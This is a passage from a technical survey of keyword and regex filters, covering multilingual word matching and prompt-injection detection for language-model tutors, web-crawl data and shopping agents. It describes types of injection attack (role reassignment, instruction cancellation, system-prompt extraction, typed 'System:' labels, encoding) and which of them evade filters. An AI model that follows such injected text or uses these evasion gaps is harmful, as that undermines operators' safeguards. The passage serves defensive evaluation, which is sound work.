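The share of confirmed matches in ordinary page text is lower than the share shown in the table. The researchers automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line of technical information that a server sends before the page. Headers account for 5,408 of the confirmed matches in Common Crawl. Without them, 6,667 confirmed matches remain out of 22,452, or about 30%.

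Only about 9 in every million Common Crawl pages had matches that were all false. Precision was still this low because even fewer pages, about 8 per million, had a confirmed injection.

A confirmed match is also not always an attack. About 4,100 of the confirmed instructions try to protect personal information or copyrighted text from AI systems. About 3,100 try to detect automated visitors, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. A filter that blocked all confirmed matches would stop an agent from reading some ordinary pages whose owners only object to AI training.

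Khodayari and colleagues do not estimate recall, and they call their figures a lower bound because their list may miss implicit, disguised, non-English or new wordings. They grouped the confirmed texts into 363 templates and found that 54 of these account for 95% of cases, which suggests that defenders could focus on a few patterns. But they used the list to select the texts, so instructions that resemble its seed phrases were bound to dominate. Copying adds to the concentration. One template, which asks for a story about a given topic, accounts for 1,463 confirmed matches on only two hosts.

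The researchers also tested how often models follow such text. They took 100 of the confirmed prompts, embedded in their original pages, then gave 13 models each page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 0.2% when they received the server's full response, partly because the longer input exceeded what some models could process. Most prompts that a filter missed would therefore have had no effect in this test, although an agent with tools could do more damage than a summarizer.

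### Inflection, spelling variants and transliteration

A keyword list needs two entries to cover English "password" and "passwords". The Russian word пароль has ten forms, five singular and five plural, and a search for пароль alone misses "смена пароля" (change of password). German joins nouns together, so a whole-word search for "Passwort" misses "Passwortänderung" (password change). Turkish adds one ending after another, as in "parolalarınızdan" (from your passwords).

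Inflection also multiplies the phrases that substitution generates. If each of the three parts in the earlier example had four forms, the 125 phrases would become 125 × 4³ = 8,000. In a language with free word order, the three parts could appear in six orders, for a total of 48,000 phrases.

Searching for a stem avoids most of this. The stem парол matches all ten forms of the Russian word for password. Short stems are riskier, because unrelated words may begin the same way. The Russian word for a code, код, also begins кодекс, a code of law. A stem search meant to protect access codes would therefore flag a question about the Labour Code.

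Vocabulary and spelling can differ between countries that share a language. "Password" is "senha" in Brazil but often "palavra-passe" in Portugal. The Chinese word is 密码 in simplified characters and 密碼 in traditional ones, and no Unicode normalization form merges the two.

Keyword lists can also miss transliterated words, which are written in the letters of another script. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and since few of them follow a standard, the word नहीं ("not") may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nahee". A list in Devanagari contains none of these spellings. Tables of look-alike characters don't help, because the Latin letters represent the word's sound and look nothing like the original. Adding romanized spellings to the list can create collisions with other languages. For example, the common Hindi word तो ("then") becomes "to", which is also a common English word.

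### Letters, digits and word boundaries in regexes

Regexes have short symbols for classes of characters. In most engines, \w stands for a word character, \d for a digit, and \s for a space or line break, while \b marks a word boundary, the point between a word character and anything else. Engines differ in which characters these symbols cover. According to Python's *re — Regular expression operations*, they cover all of Unicode by default when a program searches ordinary text. In RE2, a regex library from Google, they cover only ASCII, according to its syntax reference (2025).

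| Symbol | Python, by default | RE2 |
|---|---|---|
| \w | letters and digits of all scripts, and the underscore | A–Z, a–z, 0–9 and the underscore |
| \d | decimal digits of all scripts | 0–9 |
| \s | all Unicode spaces | the ordinary space, tab and line-break characters |
| \b | edge of a run of Unicode word characters | edge of a run of ASCII word characters |

JavaScript, like RE2, uses ASCII definitions of letters, digits and word boundaries, while the usual regex library for Rust follows Unicode by default. Python switches to ASCII if the programmer sets the ASCII flag or searches raw bytes instead of decoded text. The same pattern can therefore match different text when a company moves a filter from one program to another.

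Suppose a filter uses the pattern \bпароль\b to find "password" as a whole word, and a user sends the Russian sentence "Введите пароль." (Enter the password.) Python treats Cyrillic letters as word characters, but not spaces or full stops, so it finds a boundary on each side of the word and the pattern matches. RE2 treats all of these as non-word characters, so it finds no boundary in the sentence and the pattern fails. Tests with English sentences would not reveal this failure. In RE2, the pattern would match only if a Latin letter or an ASCII digit touched the word on both sides, which is the opposite of a whole-word search.

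RE2 has classes for scripts, such as Cyrillic and Thai, and for letters in general, so an engineer can define word boundaries explicitly. But it does not support conditions on neighbouring text, so the pattern must also match the characters before and after the word. A filter that redacts must then replace only the word itself.

The Chinese sentence 请输入密码。 has the same meaning as the Russian one, and the pattern \b密码\b fails to match it in both engines, for different reasons. Python treats all five characters before the full stop as word characters, and since Chinese does not put spaces between words, there is no boundary before 密. RE2 treats none of the characters as word characters, so it finds no boundaries.

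Hindi puts spaces between words, but whole-word search in Python still makes errors on it. Weinberg's *Clarify exactly what \w matches in UNICODE mode*, a report to Python's developers, concludes from tests that \w, the symbol for a word character, matches Unicode's letters and numbers plus the underscore. Many Hindi vowels are written as marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode puts these marks in a separate category. The word कुंजी ("key", as in a key to an online service) ends in such a mark, so Python finds no boundary between it and a following space, and a whole-word search misses it. A whole-word search for कम ("less") also wrongly matches the first two letters of कमी ("shortage"), because Python finds a word boundary before the vowel mark. Rust's library counts these marks as word characters and avoids both errors.

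Digits and spaces cause smaller gaps. A phone-number pattern written with \d matches Devanagari digits in Python but not in RE2. French typography puts a non-breaking space before a colon, which \s matches in Python but not in RE2. In RE2, a pattern for "mot de passe" (password) followed by optional spaces and a colon can therefore miss correctly typeset French. Normalizing the text with NFKC solves the spacing problem by turning the non-breaking space into an ordinary one.

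### Finding words in text without spaces

A filter can drop the boundary symbols and look for 密码 anywhere in the text, but it then also matches 密码学 (cryptography), much as a search for "password" matches "passwordless". It can also match characters from two neighboring words. The phrase 结婚的和尚未结婚的 means "those who are married and those who are not yet married". It contains 和尚, "monk", but here 和 means "and" and 尚 is part of 尚未, "not yet". Thai has the same ambiguity, since ตากลม can mean "round eyes" or "to take in the breeze", depending on where the reader divides it. A rule about spaces cannot solve these Scunthorpe problems.

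The alternative is segmentation, in which a program first divides the text into words using a dictionary or statistics. A keyword then counts only if it starts and ends at these divisions. This removes matches such as "monk" but causes new misses, since a wrong division can split a keyword or attach it to its neighbour. Some programs instead cut the text into frequent strings of characters, which may not be real words. If "enter the password" is frequent enough to form a single piece, a search for the piece "password" fails.

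### Word lists for 200 languages

In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) at Meta published Toxicity-200, lists of obscene, hateful and bullying expressions in 200 languages. They used keyword matching to try to detect insults that a translation program adds to harmless text. Professional translators worked from an English list with notes on each word's meaning and register. They added inflected forms, replaced ambiguous words with short phrases, and could suggest around forty expressions without an English equivalent. The researchers did not ask them for non-standard spellings.

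The lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a mean of 271 and a median of 143. Languages with many word forms, such as Czech (2,534 entries) and Polish (2,004), pull up the mean. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many different expressions a list covers.

The detector converts the text to lower case and looks for entries from its list between spaces or at the ends of a line. For a few languages, including Chinese, Korean and Burmese, it first splits the text and the list into frequent strings. The researchers tested it on English comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and on machine translations of them. The average in the table covers only languages with reasonably good translations.

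| Language | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.4% | 6.6% | 62.8% |
| French | 63.6% | 6.7% | 59.6% |
| Average of the translated languages | 22.8% | 2.6% | 56.0% |

A stricter detector that required two different entries lowered the English FPR to 0.4%, but its recall was only 19.7% in English and 3.2% on average. Some of the gap between languages may come from the test, because a comment whose insult was softened in translation kept its "toxic" label and counted as a miss. The worst results shown were for Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi, and Costa-jussà and colleagues suspect that the detector did not properly divide the scripts of these languages into words.

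*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, supports this suspicion. It used the same method, later called ETOX, on translations of 472,991 English sentences. It left out 27 languages because splitting the text at non-word characters did not separate the words correctly, and cutting it into frequent strings did not help. Only five of these languages (Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Shan and Thai) normally omit spaces between words. Most of the others, such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, use spaces but write many vowels as marks. The software probably treats these marks as the ends of words, as in the Hindi example above.

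For eight of the remaining languages and scripts, native speakers checked the flagged sentences. They rejected none of the 1,827 flags in Spanish and one of 898 in French, but 427 of 1,192 in Persian (35.8%) and 29 of 49 in Simplified Chinese (59.2%). The paper calls these percentages false-positive rates, but they are shares of the flagged sentences, or one minus precision. The true false-positive rate was very low even in Simplified Chinese, where 29 of almost half a million sentences were wrongly flagged. In Traditional Chinese the list flagged nothing, although a sample of 280 unflagged sentences contained two that it should have caught.

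In that sample, the reviewers counted an unflagged sentence as an error only if it contained another form of a word already on the list. They did not count insults that had no form on the list, so the sample does not measure recall.

Two years later, the group compared the lists with a trained classifier. For the dataset *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had people label short recordings of speech in 30 languages. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings for both the lists and the classifier. The researchers set the classifier's threshold for each language so that its precision was usually at least 30%, or as high as the list's if that was higher.

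| Language | List: precision | List: recall | Classifier: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 17% | 89% | 94% |
| Polish | 12% | 88% | 79% |
| Persian | 7% | 68% | 36% |
| English | 40% | 31% | 67% |
| Hindi | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Urdu | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Average of 30 languages | 17% | 35% | 58% |

The classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.38, twice the list's 0.19. In Polish and Persian, the list found more toxic recordings than the classifier, but with much lower precision. Word division may explain why the list failed in Hindi and Chinese. It is a less convincing explanation for Urdu, where the list also found no toxic recordings even though writers generally separate words.

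The high recall in Finnish and Polish probably overstates what the lists can do. The researchers had used the same lists to choose many of the recordings, so the test contained more listed words than ordinary speech would. The lists found more than 80% of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and threats of violence, which can be expressed without offensive words. In English, the least reliable entries were mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool". Costa-jussà and colleagues planned to use the classifier to improve the lists.

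### Prompt-injection patterns in English and Portuguese

English and Portuguese share a script and put spaces between words, so comparing them largely separates the effect of language from the problems of word division. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* makes this comparison in testing the defences of a programming tutor for Brazilian institutions, where the usual attacker is a student who wants the finished solution. The first layer has 30 regexes for English attacks, Portuguese attacks and requests for complete answers. Further layers remove control characters, limit input length, validate the output format and check for attempts to break out of the markers around the student's text.

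The test set has 480 queries, 369 of them attacks and 111 legitimate. A language model helped write them, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The regexes alone blocked 112 attacks and missed 257, or 69.65% (95% interval 65.0% to 74.3%). The full pipeline missed 171, or 46.34%. Neither flagged a legitimate query.

The paper also reports miss rates of 25.1% for English and 73.5% for Portuguese. According to the table's caption, these rates are for the full pipeline, not the regexes alone. The counts are consistent with this, since 52 misses among 207 English attacks and 119 among 162 Portuguese attacks add up to the pipeline's 171.

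The paper does not report the regex layer's results by language, but its other figures limit what they could be. The regexes run first and block any query they match, so they must have missed all 171 attacks that the full pipeline missed, plus 86 that it caught. At most 43 of those 86 can be Portuguese, because the pipeline caught only 43 Portuguese attacks. The regexes alone therefore missed between 95 and 138 English attacks (45.9% to 66.7%) and between 119 and 162 Portuguese ones (73.5% to 100%). The miss rate was higher for Portuguese by between 7 and 54 percentage points.

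For the full pipeline, the gap varied a lot between types of attack.

| Type of attack | Missed in English | Missed in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a new role | 0% | 100% |
| Cancelling its instructions | 0% | 55.6% |
| Hiding the request in a format such as code | 0% | 43.3% |
| Escalating over several messages | 52.0% | 100% |
| Asking for the hidden instructions | 52.9% | 100% |
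| Encoding or disguising the text | 60.0% | 41.7% |

Disguised text, for which vocabulary matters least, was the only type that the pipeline missed more often in English. The researchers attribute the overall gap mainly to missing patterns, as 34% of the Portuguese attack patterns had no corresponding regex. Another 22% of the Portuguese samples were literal translations of English attacks that kept the meaning but changed the syntax. Accented letters contributed to 12% of the Portuguese misses, and accent folding could prevent some of these.

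Inflection also matters, as one of the published patterns shows. It looks for "ignorar", the Portuguese infinitive "to ignore", followed by a word for "everything" or "all". Portuguese commands normally use the imperative, which has a different ending, so this pattern on its own matches descriptions of ignoring something better than orders to do so. Translating an English keyword with a dictionary easily leads to this mistake because the two forms are identical in English.

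The patterns raised no false alarms on 111 legitimate queries, but by the rule of three the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7% (3/111). The paper's exact calculation gives almost the same limit. If half of the legitimate queries were in Portuguese, the limit for that language would be about 5.4%. The evidence is also limited because the queries were synthetic and the researchers had adjusted the patterns to avoid matching typical student questions. One pattern matches "give", "full" and "solution" in that order. It doesn't match a request for a hint, as intended, but it would match "Can you give me feedback on my full solution?"

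The missed attacks did little harm in this test. The researchers sent the 171 attacks that had passed the pipeline to a language model instructed to act as a tutor. The model provider's content filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. However, a regex-based program judged the tutor's replies and may have overlooked subtle hints at the solution.

### Seventy-five patterns with high precision

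A longer list doesn't guarantee higher recall, at least across different test sets. The regex layer in *The Mirror Design Pattern* has 75 hand-written patterns for ten types of attack. The paper reports a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 14.1%, compared with a recall of about 30% for the tutor's 30 patterns. The tutor's patterns had the advantage of a narrow task, because the researchers wrote them for the kinds of requests in the test.

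Other languages probably explain only part of the low recall. The test covers English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but about three quarters of the attacks in the corresponding training data are in English. If the test has a similar mix, the patterns must have missed most of the English attacks too. Even if they caught no attacks in the other three languages, an overall recall of 14.1% would mean they caught only about 19% of the English ones.

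The reported precision of 99.2% doesn't fit the test set that the paper describes, which has 248 attacks and 276 legitimate texts. A recall of 14.1% means 35 detected attacks, so the precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. Reaching 99.2% with one false alarm would require at least 117 detected attacks, which at the same recall means a test set with more than 800 attacks. The result may come from a larger set, such as one from an earlier stage of the project.

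If 1 in 1,000 live messages were an attack, the precision of the 75 patterns would fall to about 12%, assuming the original figure came from a dataset with about the same proportion of attacks as the one in the paper.

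## List markers, arrows, role labels and other structural patterns

Engineers have to write keywords separately for each language, but a numbered list looks much the same in English and Portuguese. Structural markers therefore seem to give a filter evidence that does not depend on vocabulary. Numbered steps suggest a procedure, and dangerous instructions often come as steps. Arrows suggest a sequence, and a line that opens with "System:" suggests that the writer is trying to speak with the operator's authority. Some output filters also treat a numbered list of instructions as a sign that the model is revealing its system prompt.

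All of these markers also occur in harmless text, some much more often than others. The largest difference is between markers that identify the speaker in the model's input and markers that only arrange text.

### Markers that carry a role

A chat model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools as a single stream of text. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit organization that publishes security guidance, describes this lack of a clear separation between instructions and data as the weakness behind prompt injection. Early users created a separation themselves by typing "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" where they wanted the answer. Without such labels, according to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a model asked for the sum of 1 and 1 might simply have continued with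 another question. Developers later replaced the typed labels with role tags, which software adds in four steps:

1. The application stores each message together with its role, such as system, user or tool.
2. A template puts an opening and a closing marker around each message.
3. The software converts these markers into reserved tokens, which it normally doesn't produce from anything a user types.
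4. The model reads all the tokens as one sequence.

Users have little reason to write such a marker themselves, so a copy of one in a message or a web page is suspicious. The main exceptions are documentation, source code and questions about language models. Each model family writes the same role with different tokens, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how models react to errors under different role labels, therefore lists the markers of every model it tests. A filter written for one family's markers can miss those of another, so a gateway that forwards requests to many models needs patterns for all of them.

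Applications can also have their own markers, like those the Brazilian programming tutor puts around the student's text. How much a match means depends on which marker the operator chooses. Legitimate text will almost never contain a long random string generated for each request, but half the questions in a programming course may contain a code fence (three backticks on a line of their own).

Agents often exchange structured messages in which the role is a named field. OWASP's *Input threats* lists forging or altering such messages as a separate threat from prompt injection. A program that parses a message can check which component set the role field, but a regex that looks for "role" and "system" close together can't. The regex would also match an article about the role of the immune system.

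| Marker | Who normally writes it | Ordinary text that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved role marker | software that assembles the model's input | documentation and code for language models |
| Operator's own delimiter | the application | almost none if random, a lot if it is a code fence |
| Typed role label | anyone | support tickets, plays, interview transcripts |
| List number, arrow or heading | anyone | recipes, manuals, exams |

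The formula for precision shows how much these differences matter. Dividing precision by one minus precision gives

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F.

Here π is again the share of messages that are hostile, while R and F are the shares of hostile and legitimate messages that contain the marker. R/F therefore measures how strong the marker is as evidence. In two invented examples, 1 message in 1,000 is hostile. If numbered lists appear in 20% of hostile messages and 10% of legitimate ones, R/F is 2, and a message with a numbered list has a 0.2% chance of being hostile. If a reserved role marker appears in 2% of hostile messages and 0.001% of legitimate ones, R/F is 2,000 and the chance is 67%. The role marker is much stronger evidence, although it appears in only a tenth as many hostile messages.

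### Typed role labels

A filter could ignore a typed "System:" if models relied only on their role tags, because the typed label would be ordinary text. Ye and colleagues tested this in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognize the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on those activations.

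The researchers then applied the classifier to user messages from 200 real conversations. The style of the text affected the result more than its tag did. When the researchers put the messages in tool tags, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from a user. The probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%.

Typed claims about the role also had an effect. Ye and colleagues placed the same request in 212 frames, 24% of which stated in plain words or with a typed header that the text came from the user. These frames made up the entire top 5% by user probability. This is a good reason for filters to check for typed labels, even if the labels have no formal meaning in the software. The result for style is less encouraging for pattern matching, because text can register as a user's message without any label for a pattern to match.

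The system role behaved differently. The measured probability that text was a system message fell steadily with its distance from the start of the input, and inserting real system tags further down made no difference. A typed "System:" in the middle of a conversation may have less authority than the people who write such patterns assume, but this measurement used real tags, so it doesn't settle the question.

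Role labels are also words, so patterns that match them have the same problems as keyword patterns. A pattern for a line that begins with "System:" works in German, Polish and Swedish, which use the same word. It misses the Spanish "Sistema:", the Russian "Система:" and the Chinese "系统：", which ends in a full-width colon. NFKC turns this colon into an ordinary one, but the filter still needs an entry for the word. Each new entry can also match harmless text, as with the Czech support ticket. A pattern for "Assistant:" can wrongly flag English film credits, where the label usually comes before a person's name.

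### Numbering a recipe

List numbers contain no vocabulary, but they vary widely. *Ready-made Counter Styles* (2025), a catalogue from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, has 181 numbering styles for more than 45 writing systems. It has grown since W3C's *Internationalization (i18n)* (2023) announced 177 styles for 44 writing systems. W3C tries to include only styles in regular use, and it leaves out possible alphabetical lists for several European languages because it has not seen good evidence that they are widely used.

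Only a few of the 181 styles use the digits 0 to 9, namely ordinary numbering, a version with leading zeros, and computing number systems such as octal. The others use different digits, letters, syllables or special symbols. The punctuation after the number also varies, and W3C expects authors to change it much more often than the numbers themselves.

Suppose a filter detects numbered steps by matching one or two digits from 0 to 9 at the start of a line, followed by a full stop or closing parenthesis and then a space. It is run on a pancake recipe whose second step is to add the flour and milk. The table shows whether the filter finds that step when it is numbered in different ways. It also shows the results after NFKC normalization, and the results on the original text if the pattern accepts decimal digits from every script, as Python's `\d` does by default.

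| Convention | Step 2 begins with | Simple pattern | After NFKC | Digits of all scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western digits | 2. | yes | yes | yes |
| Western digits in parentheses | (2) | no | no | no |
| Western digits, Chinese punctuation | 2、 | no | no | no |
| Latin letters | b. | no | no | no |
| Roman numerals | ii. | no | no | no |
| Circled numbers | ② | no | no | no |
| Number and full stop in one character | ⒉ | no | yes | no |
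| Full-width digits | ２． | no | no | no |
| Arabic-Indic digits | ٢. | no | no | yes |
| Urdu digits and full stop | ۲۔ | no | no | no |
| Devanagari digits | २. | no | no | yes |
| Chinese numerals | 二、 | no | no | no |
| Chinese ordinals | 第二步 | no | no | no |

None of the evaluations described so far reports separate results for list styles or arrows. The table follows from the definitions of the pattern and the characters, so it doesn't show how any real filter performs. It also gives each convention the same weight. Many people who write in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese use Western digits, so the pattern would find more of their lists than the number of "no" rows suggests.

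NFKC converts the white circled ② to an ordinary 2, but the pattern still doesn't match because no full stop follows the digit. It leaves the black ❷ unchanged because Unicode defines a plain equivalent only for the white version. The full-width digit and full stop become "2.", but the pattern also requires a space after them, which Japanese and Chinese writers usually omit.

The W3C catalogue has several styles for Chinese numerals but none for Chinese ordinals such as 第二步 ("step two"). It also omits keycap emoji, which show a digit in a small square and which social media users often put before the steps of a recipe. Each consists of an ordinary digit, a variation selector and a combining keycap, so the simple pattern finds the digit but no full stop.

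On web pages, list numbers may be missing from the text because the browser generates them from the list tags and counter style. A filter that reads the page's source therefore has to look for the tags. If another program has already removed the markup, the steps may reach the filter as lines without numbers.

### Arrows

Arrows have fewer variants but are spread over more parts of Unicode. A writer can put the whole pancake recipe on one line, with an arrow between "beat the eggs" and "add the flour". One pattern might match the typed arrow (`->`), and another might match any character in Unicode's main arrow block, U+2190 to U+21FF. The following table, like the table of list numbers, is derived from the definitions.

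| Arrow | Typed-arrow pattern | Arrow-block pattern | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| -> | yes | no | C++ code |
| => | no | no | JavaScript code |
| > | no | no | "Settings > Privacy", quoted emails |
| → | no | yes | chemical equations, train routes |
| ← | no | yes | "Back" buttons |
| ➡ | no | no | social media posts |
| ⟶ | no | no | mathematics |

The last two arrows look like those in the main block but have code points outside it. None of the four normalization forms turns → into a hyphen and a greater-than sign, so a filter needs a separate list of arrows and their typed forms.

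Arabic and Hebrew are written from right to left, so ← can mean "then" in a Hebrew recipe and "back" on an English website. A pattern that accepts only right-pointing arrows misses the recipe, but extending it to accept ← makes it match the website as well.

### What wider patterns also match

An engineer could widen the pattern until it matches every row in the first table. Each change makes it match more steps, but also lines unrelated to steps.

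| Change | Step it now finds | Other line it now matches |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a single letter | b. | "J. Smith, Editor" |
| Allow Roman numerals | ii. | "mix. Then leave the batter to rest" |
| Make the space optional | ２． after NFKC | "1.5 cups of milk" |
| Make the full stop optional | ② after NFKC | "2 eggs" |
| Allow Chinese numerals | 二、 | "二、三月份" (February and March) |
| Allow Chinese ordinals | 第二步 | "第二天" (the next day) |

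The second row applies only to a recipe whose lines break at a fixed width, as in many plain-text emails, so that "mix." can start a line. Checking for valid Roman numerals doesn't help, because MIX is 1009. The next two changes make the filter match the recipe's ingredient list as well as its method.

A filter can remove many of these accidental matches by requiring several markers in the right order, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the start of successive items. It then needs the correct order for each script. The short Russian style in the W3C catalogue leaves out five letters, including й, so к comes directly after и. Japanese lists can follow the modern syllable order or the order of an old poem, the iroha. Arabic has a traditional numbering order, the abjad, that differs from dictionary order. In Hebrew, the numbers 15 and 16 have special forms because the regular ones closely resemble the name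 of God.

In Arabic abjad lists, the fifth marker is the letter heh, which can look like the digit 5, so writers add an invisible zero-width joiner to distinguish the two. A filter that treats every zero-width joiner as a sign of evasion will flag such a list once it reaches the fifth item.

Checking the order of the markers helps the filter find lists, but pancake recipes, exam questions, meeting agendas and assembly instructions are lists too. A match therefore can't indicate danger without other evidence, however many numbering styles the pattern covers. Without that evidence, widening the pattern mainly extends the English filter's existing false positives to speakers of other languages, along with whatever it catches.

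### A scanner on product data and on varied text

One published scanner combines structural patterns with other signals. It is part of A-VIP, a set of protections for AP2, Google's protocol for AI agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). A-VIP mainly checks signed data such as the contents of the shopping cart. The scanner is a secondary layer that scans a merchant's text before the shopping agent's model processes it.

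The scanner has three channels. The first uses a language model's numerical representations of text to measure how closely the merchant's text resembles the user's request. The second consists of 13 regexes in eight families. The third looks for the names of certain payment tools, or for at least two different email addresses together with a phrase about payment. Each channel passes, flags or blocks the text, and the most severe result applies.

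Most of the regex families target wording, including false claims of authority ("official advisory"), attempts to give the agent a new identity, and demands to rank a product first. One family covers Hebrew and Unicode imperatives. Others depend more on form, such as the one for code blocks and the fields where a program records a task's state.

Louck and colleagues also list which encodings the scanner handles:

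| Handled without a separate decoding step | Partly handled | Not handled |
|---|---|---|
| Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, zero-width characters, full-width Latin letters | identifiers split across several fields | Base64 |
| HTML entities, HTML comments, code fences | | URL encoding |
| prose in Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hebrew | | |

The list includes no detection rates, and the researchers did not test text with several layers of encoding. In a test with 24 attacks, the scanner blocked 23 and flagged the other. For comparison, the researchers ran a set of regexes for broken delimiters, imperative verbs and added procedures. The regexes blocked 10 of the 24 attacks and flagged another 9, for a total of 79%. Their reported score implies that they raised no false alarms on 200 benign texts. This is close to a measurement of structural patterns, but the set also includes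 verb patterns, and with only 24 attacks, the 95% interval for the 79% runs from about 60% to 91%.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless shopping carts that Louck and colleagues built from public product data. By the rule of three, this puts the FPR on similar text below about 0.3%. The researchers also used these carts to calibrate the scanner, so they were not an independent test. They chose a setting of 0.20 for the similarity channel and found no false alarms between 0.10 and 0.28, but the FPR reached 35.9% at 0.40.

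They then wrote 50 more varied texts as a stress test. These included long product descriptions, return and warranty policies, developer documentation, reviews full of emoji, and prose in Spanish, French, German and Hebrew. The scanner wrongly flagged six, or 12%, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 23.8%. Even the lower end is almost nineteen times the 0.3% limit from the carts, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Product data contains few policies, tutorials or code blocks, so the carts included little text that the regexes could wrongly flag.

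The six false alarms fell into three pairs:

- Two were Hebrew policy texts that matched the regex for imperatives. Its examples include the Hebrew words for "must" and "regulation", and the second of these, *takanon*, is also the usual title for the terms and conditions of an Israeli online shop.
- Two were texts with code blocks that also contained verbs about payment, as documentation for a payment service naturally does.
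- Two were tutorials with numbered steps.

The eight families include one for Hebrew but none for Spanish, French or German. Of these four languages, only Hebrew had false alarms from a language-specific pattern. Two texts are far too few to estimate a false positive rate for Hebrew, but they illustrate how adding imperatives for a new language can cause false alarms. The tutorials are the closest thing to published evidence that list markers cause false alarms. The breakdown gives the type of text but not the string that matched, so the cause may have been the wording of the steps rather than their numbers.

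All of these rates are for the whole scanner. Louck and colleagues prove that adding a channel to the scanner can't reduce the number of blocked attacks. Adding a channel also can't reduce the number of wrongly blocked texts, just as adding normalized copies can't. Fixing the false alarms therefore means changing the existing patterns or exempting some text from them.

The researchers propose exempting websites with developer documentation, requiring an AP2-specific identifier alongside a regex match, and adjusting the imperatives for each language. They expect these changes to bring the false positive rate on real merchants' text to 2% or less without lowering recall, but they have not tested this. By the rule of three, they would need at least 150 new texts with no false alarms to support the 2% figure.

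## How matches become a decision, and how the decision is measured

A filter with several patterns needs a rule for turning their matches into one decision. The A-VIP shopping scanner applies the most severe result from any of its channels. Other filters add up points, or give a match more weight if certain words appear near it. The choice of rule can change a filter's recall and FPR as much as the patterns do. The way researchers count the results can have as large an effect, especially if the filter can refer a message to a human instead of allowing or blocking it.

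### When any match blocks

The simplest rule blocks a message as soon as one pattern matches. According to OWASP CRS's *Self-Contained Mode*, this used to be the default for the CRS firewall rules. It is easy to understand, and it is fast because the firewall stops checking after the first match. But the log then contains only that match, so an engineer who corrects one false alarm may then discover another. OWASP CRS has discouraged this mode since version 3.0.

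Under this rule, the filter blocks every message that at least one pattern matches. Adding a pattern, like adding a normalized copy or scanner channel, can block more messages but can't unblock any, so recall and FPR can only rise or stay the same.

Precision can move in either direction. Suppose a new pattern catches an additional share ΔR of hostile messages and wrongly flags an additional share ΔF of legitimate ones. If R and F are the recall and FPR before the change, precision rises only if

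ΔR / ΔF > R / F.

In other words, on the messages that only it matches, the new pattern has to be stronger evidence than the old filter was overall.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) supplemented the regexes of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, with a component that compares a text with known attacks and accepts synonyms. On one public test set, the F1 score rose from 0.033 to 0.378, with no additional false alarms on 56 harmless texts. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the component added ten false alarms, which raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

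If the first set had no false alarms, its F1 scores correspond to a recall of 1.7% before the change and 23.3% after it. For a mixture of the attacks from that set and the harmless texts from NotInject, R/F was about 2 and ΔR/ΔF about 7, so precision would have improved even though the number of false alarms more than quadrupled. The 56 harmless texts were also too few to reveal the problem reliably, because a component that wrongly flags 2.9% of harmless texts has about a 19% chance of passing 56 of them without a false alarm.

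Small error rates add up in a long list of patterns. Suppose a filter has 93 patterns, each with an FPR of 0.1%, and they match legitimate messages independently of each other. The chance that a legitimate message passes all of them is 0.999⁹³, or about 91.1%, so the filter blocks about 8.9% of legitimate messages. To keep the total at 0.1%, each pattern could match only about 1 legitimate message in 93,000.

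Real patterns are not independent. A tutorial on prompt injection may match ten of them but counts as one false alarm, so overlap lowers the filter's FPR. With the same individual rates, that FPR could be as low as 0.1% if all patterns match the same messages, or as high as 9.3% if no message matches more than one. An engineer therefore can't work out a filter's FPR from separate tests of its patterns and has to run the whole list on the same legitimate texts.

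### Points and thresholds

A scoring filter gives each pattern a weight and blocks a message when the total reaches a threshold t:

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ t,

where mᵢ is 1 if pattern i matches and 0 if it does not. As long as no weight is negative, adding a pattern still can't unblock anything.

In CRS, a critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. Version 4 keeps these weights, according to the OWASP CRS upgrade guide (2026). The recommended threshold for requests is 5, so a notice and a warning together block a request, but two notices don't. Most rules for incoming attacks add 5 points each, so at this threshold the system behaves much like the older mode, in which any match blocks the request. Adding up points matters only for minor violations.

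A threshold of 10 would require two critical matches. In the idealised example with 93 independent patterns, requiring two matches lowers the FPR from 8.9% to 0.4%. The improvement is smaller in practice because false matches tend to occur together.

Raising the threshold mainly lets through attacks that few patterns cover. CRS has more than 50 rules for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, so a real case easily scores 15 or 20. A rare attack that matches a single critical rule scores 5 and gets through at any higher threshold. A prompt filter with many English patterns and few Portuguese ones has the same imbalance, so raising its threshold would probably let Portuguese attacks through first, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

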